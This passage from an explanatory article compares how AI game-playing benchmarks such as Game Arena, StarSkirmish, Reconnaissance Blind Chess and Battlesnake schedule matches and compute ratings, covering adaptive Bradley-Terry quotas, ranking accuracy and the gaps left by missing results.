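1. Each pair starts with a quota, usually 20 matches in each playing order.
2. Every four minutes or so, the scheduler fits Bradley-Terry ratings with a prior and estimates how certain it is which of the two models is better.
3. Up to 95 per cent confidence, the quota stays the same. Above that, it shrinks towards zero. At 98 per cent, for instance, a quota of 100 falls to 78.
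4. If later results reduce the confidence, the quota grows again.

The variance behind this confidence has the same form as effective resistance, with each match weighted by p(1 − p). Matches against common opponents therefore help settle the comparison between two agents, but the adaptive method of Rowland and colleagues does not allow this. Pairs within 40 Elo points used 96 per cent of their quota, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 16 per cent.

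Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess round robin with 18 models and 6,120 matches. Using 1,462 of those matches, the scheduler produced an order with a Kendall's τ of 0.978 against the full ranking. The same number of evenly spread matches gave 0.959, and an even spread needed two and a half times as many matches to reach the scheduler's τ. In a simulation with 20 models of known strength, the scheduler used 31 per cent of the matches and had a τ of 0.940 with the true order, compared with 0.959 for the full round robin. Any bias from the adaptive pairings was small in these tests, but the simulation excluded cycles by design.

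The scheduler counted each match in the two team games as four independent results, so it understated the uncertainty in the ordering. In simulations of one of these games, counting each match once reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs among those classed as settled from 1.7 to 0.3 per cent. A least-squares variance calculation would also understate uncertainty if it treated linked results as independent.

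Few pairs of models on the platform have no results at all. Six models left in early October before they could meet all the newcomers, which left gaps in 293 of 6,972 combinations of pair and game. The lack of poker results for 11 models is a larger gap. Each game has equal weight in the overall ranking, so a model that would do badly at poker benefits from not playing it. The top-rated model, Gemini 4 Carbon, shows how much a single game can matter. It has no poker rating, and it came last at Dots and Boxes, a game of drawing lines to complete squares.

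Plain least squares would fit Game Arena's wins and losses poorly, because the chess ratings span 1,648 Elo points, far beyond the range in which the method's straight line is accurate. It might fit margins of victory better. The platform records these as chips in poker and boxes in Dots and Boxes, but its ranking reduces every result to a win, a tie or a loss. Its earlier poker ranking counted chips.

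Other competitions use different schedules and ratings, but none of those described here uses least squares:

| Competition | Who plays whom | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Game Arena | Nearly all pairs, with more matches for close ones | Bradley-Terry |
| StarSkirmish, first version | Every pair six times | Elo, fitted to all games at once |
| StarSkirmish, second version | Each agent against a fixed group of opponents | Average win rate |
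| Reconnaissance Blind Chess | Agents that are connected to the server | Bayesian Elo, minus a penalty for uncertainty |
| Battlesnake | Several agents in each game | TrueSkill |

In StarSkirmish, language models have an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) reports a round robin between 50 such programs and 12 others, which took 11,346 games at six per pair. The next version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), scores each program only against a fixed group of mostly human-written opponents. Because every program faces the same opponents equally often, least squares would rank the programs in the same order as their win rates.

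A fixed group of opponents also encourages specialisation. The programs' authors can practise against some of these opponents during their hour, and McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against the seven strongest. This may reflect better preparation in general or skill at beating those seven. Matches against unfamiliar programs would help to show which.

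The last two competitions allow for uncertainty in the rating itself. Reconnaissance Blind Chess' *Ranking Protocol* subtracts a fifth of the confidence bound from each agent's rating and leaves out agents with fewer than ten games. A newcomer with one lucky win therefore can't lead the table, though it could under plain least squares. Battlesnake uses TrueSkill, which represents each agent's skill as a bell curve that narrows as the agent plays more games.

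Organisers often check such ratings on the games that produced them. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), a round robin between negotiating agents, Elo ratings identified the winner in 90 per cent of the games used to compute them. The study rightly calls its ratings descriptive and bases no statistical test on them. Predicting games left out of the calculation would be a harder test. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) supplements Elo with α-Rank and a version of Bradley-Terry that models ties, because Elo ratings can't represent a cycle.
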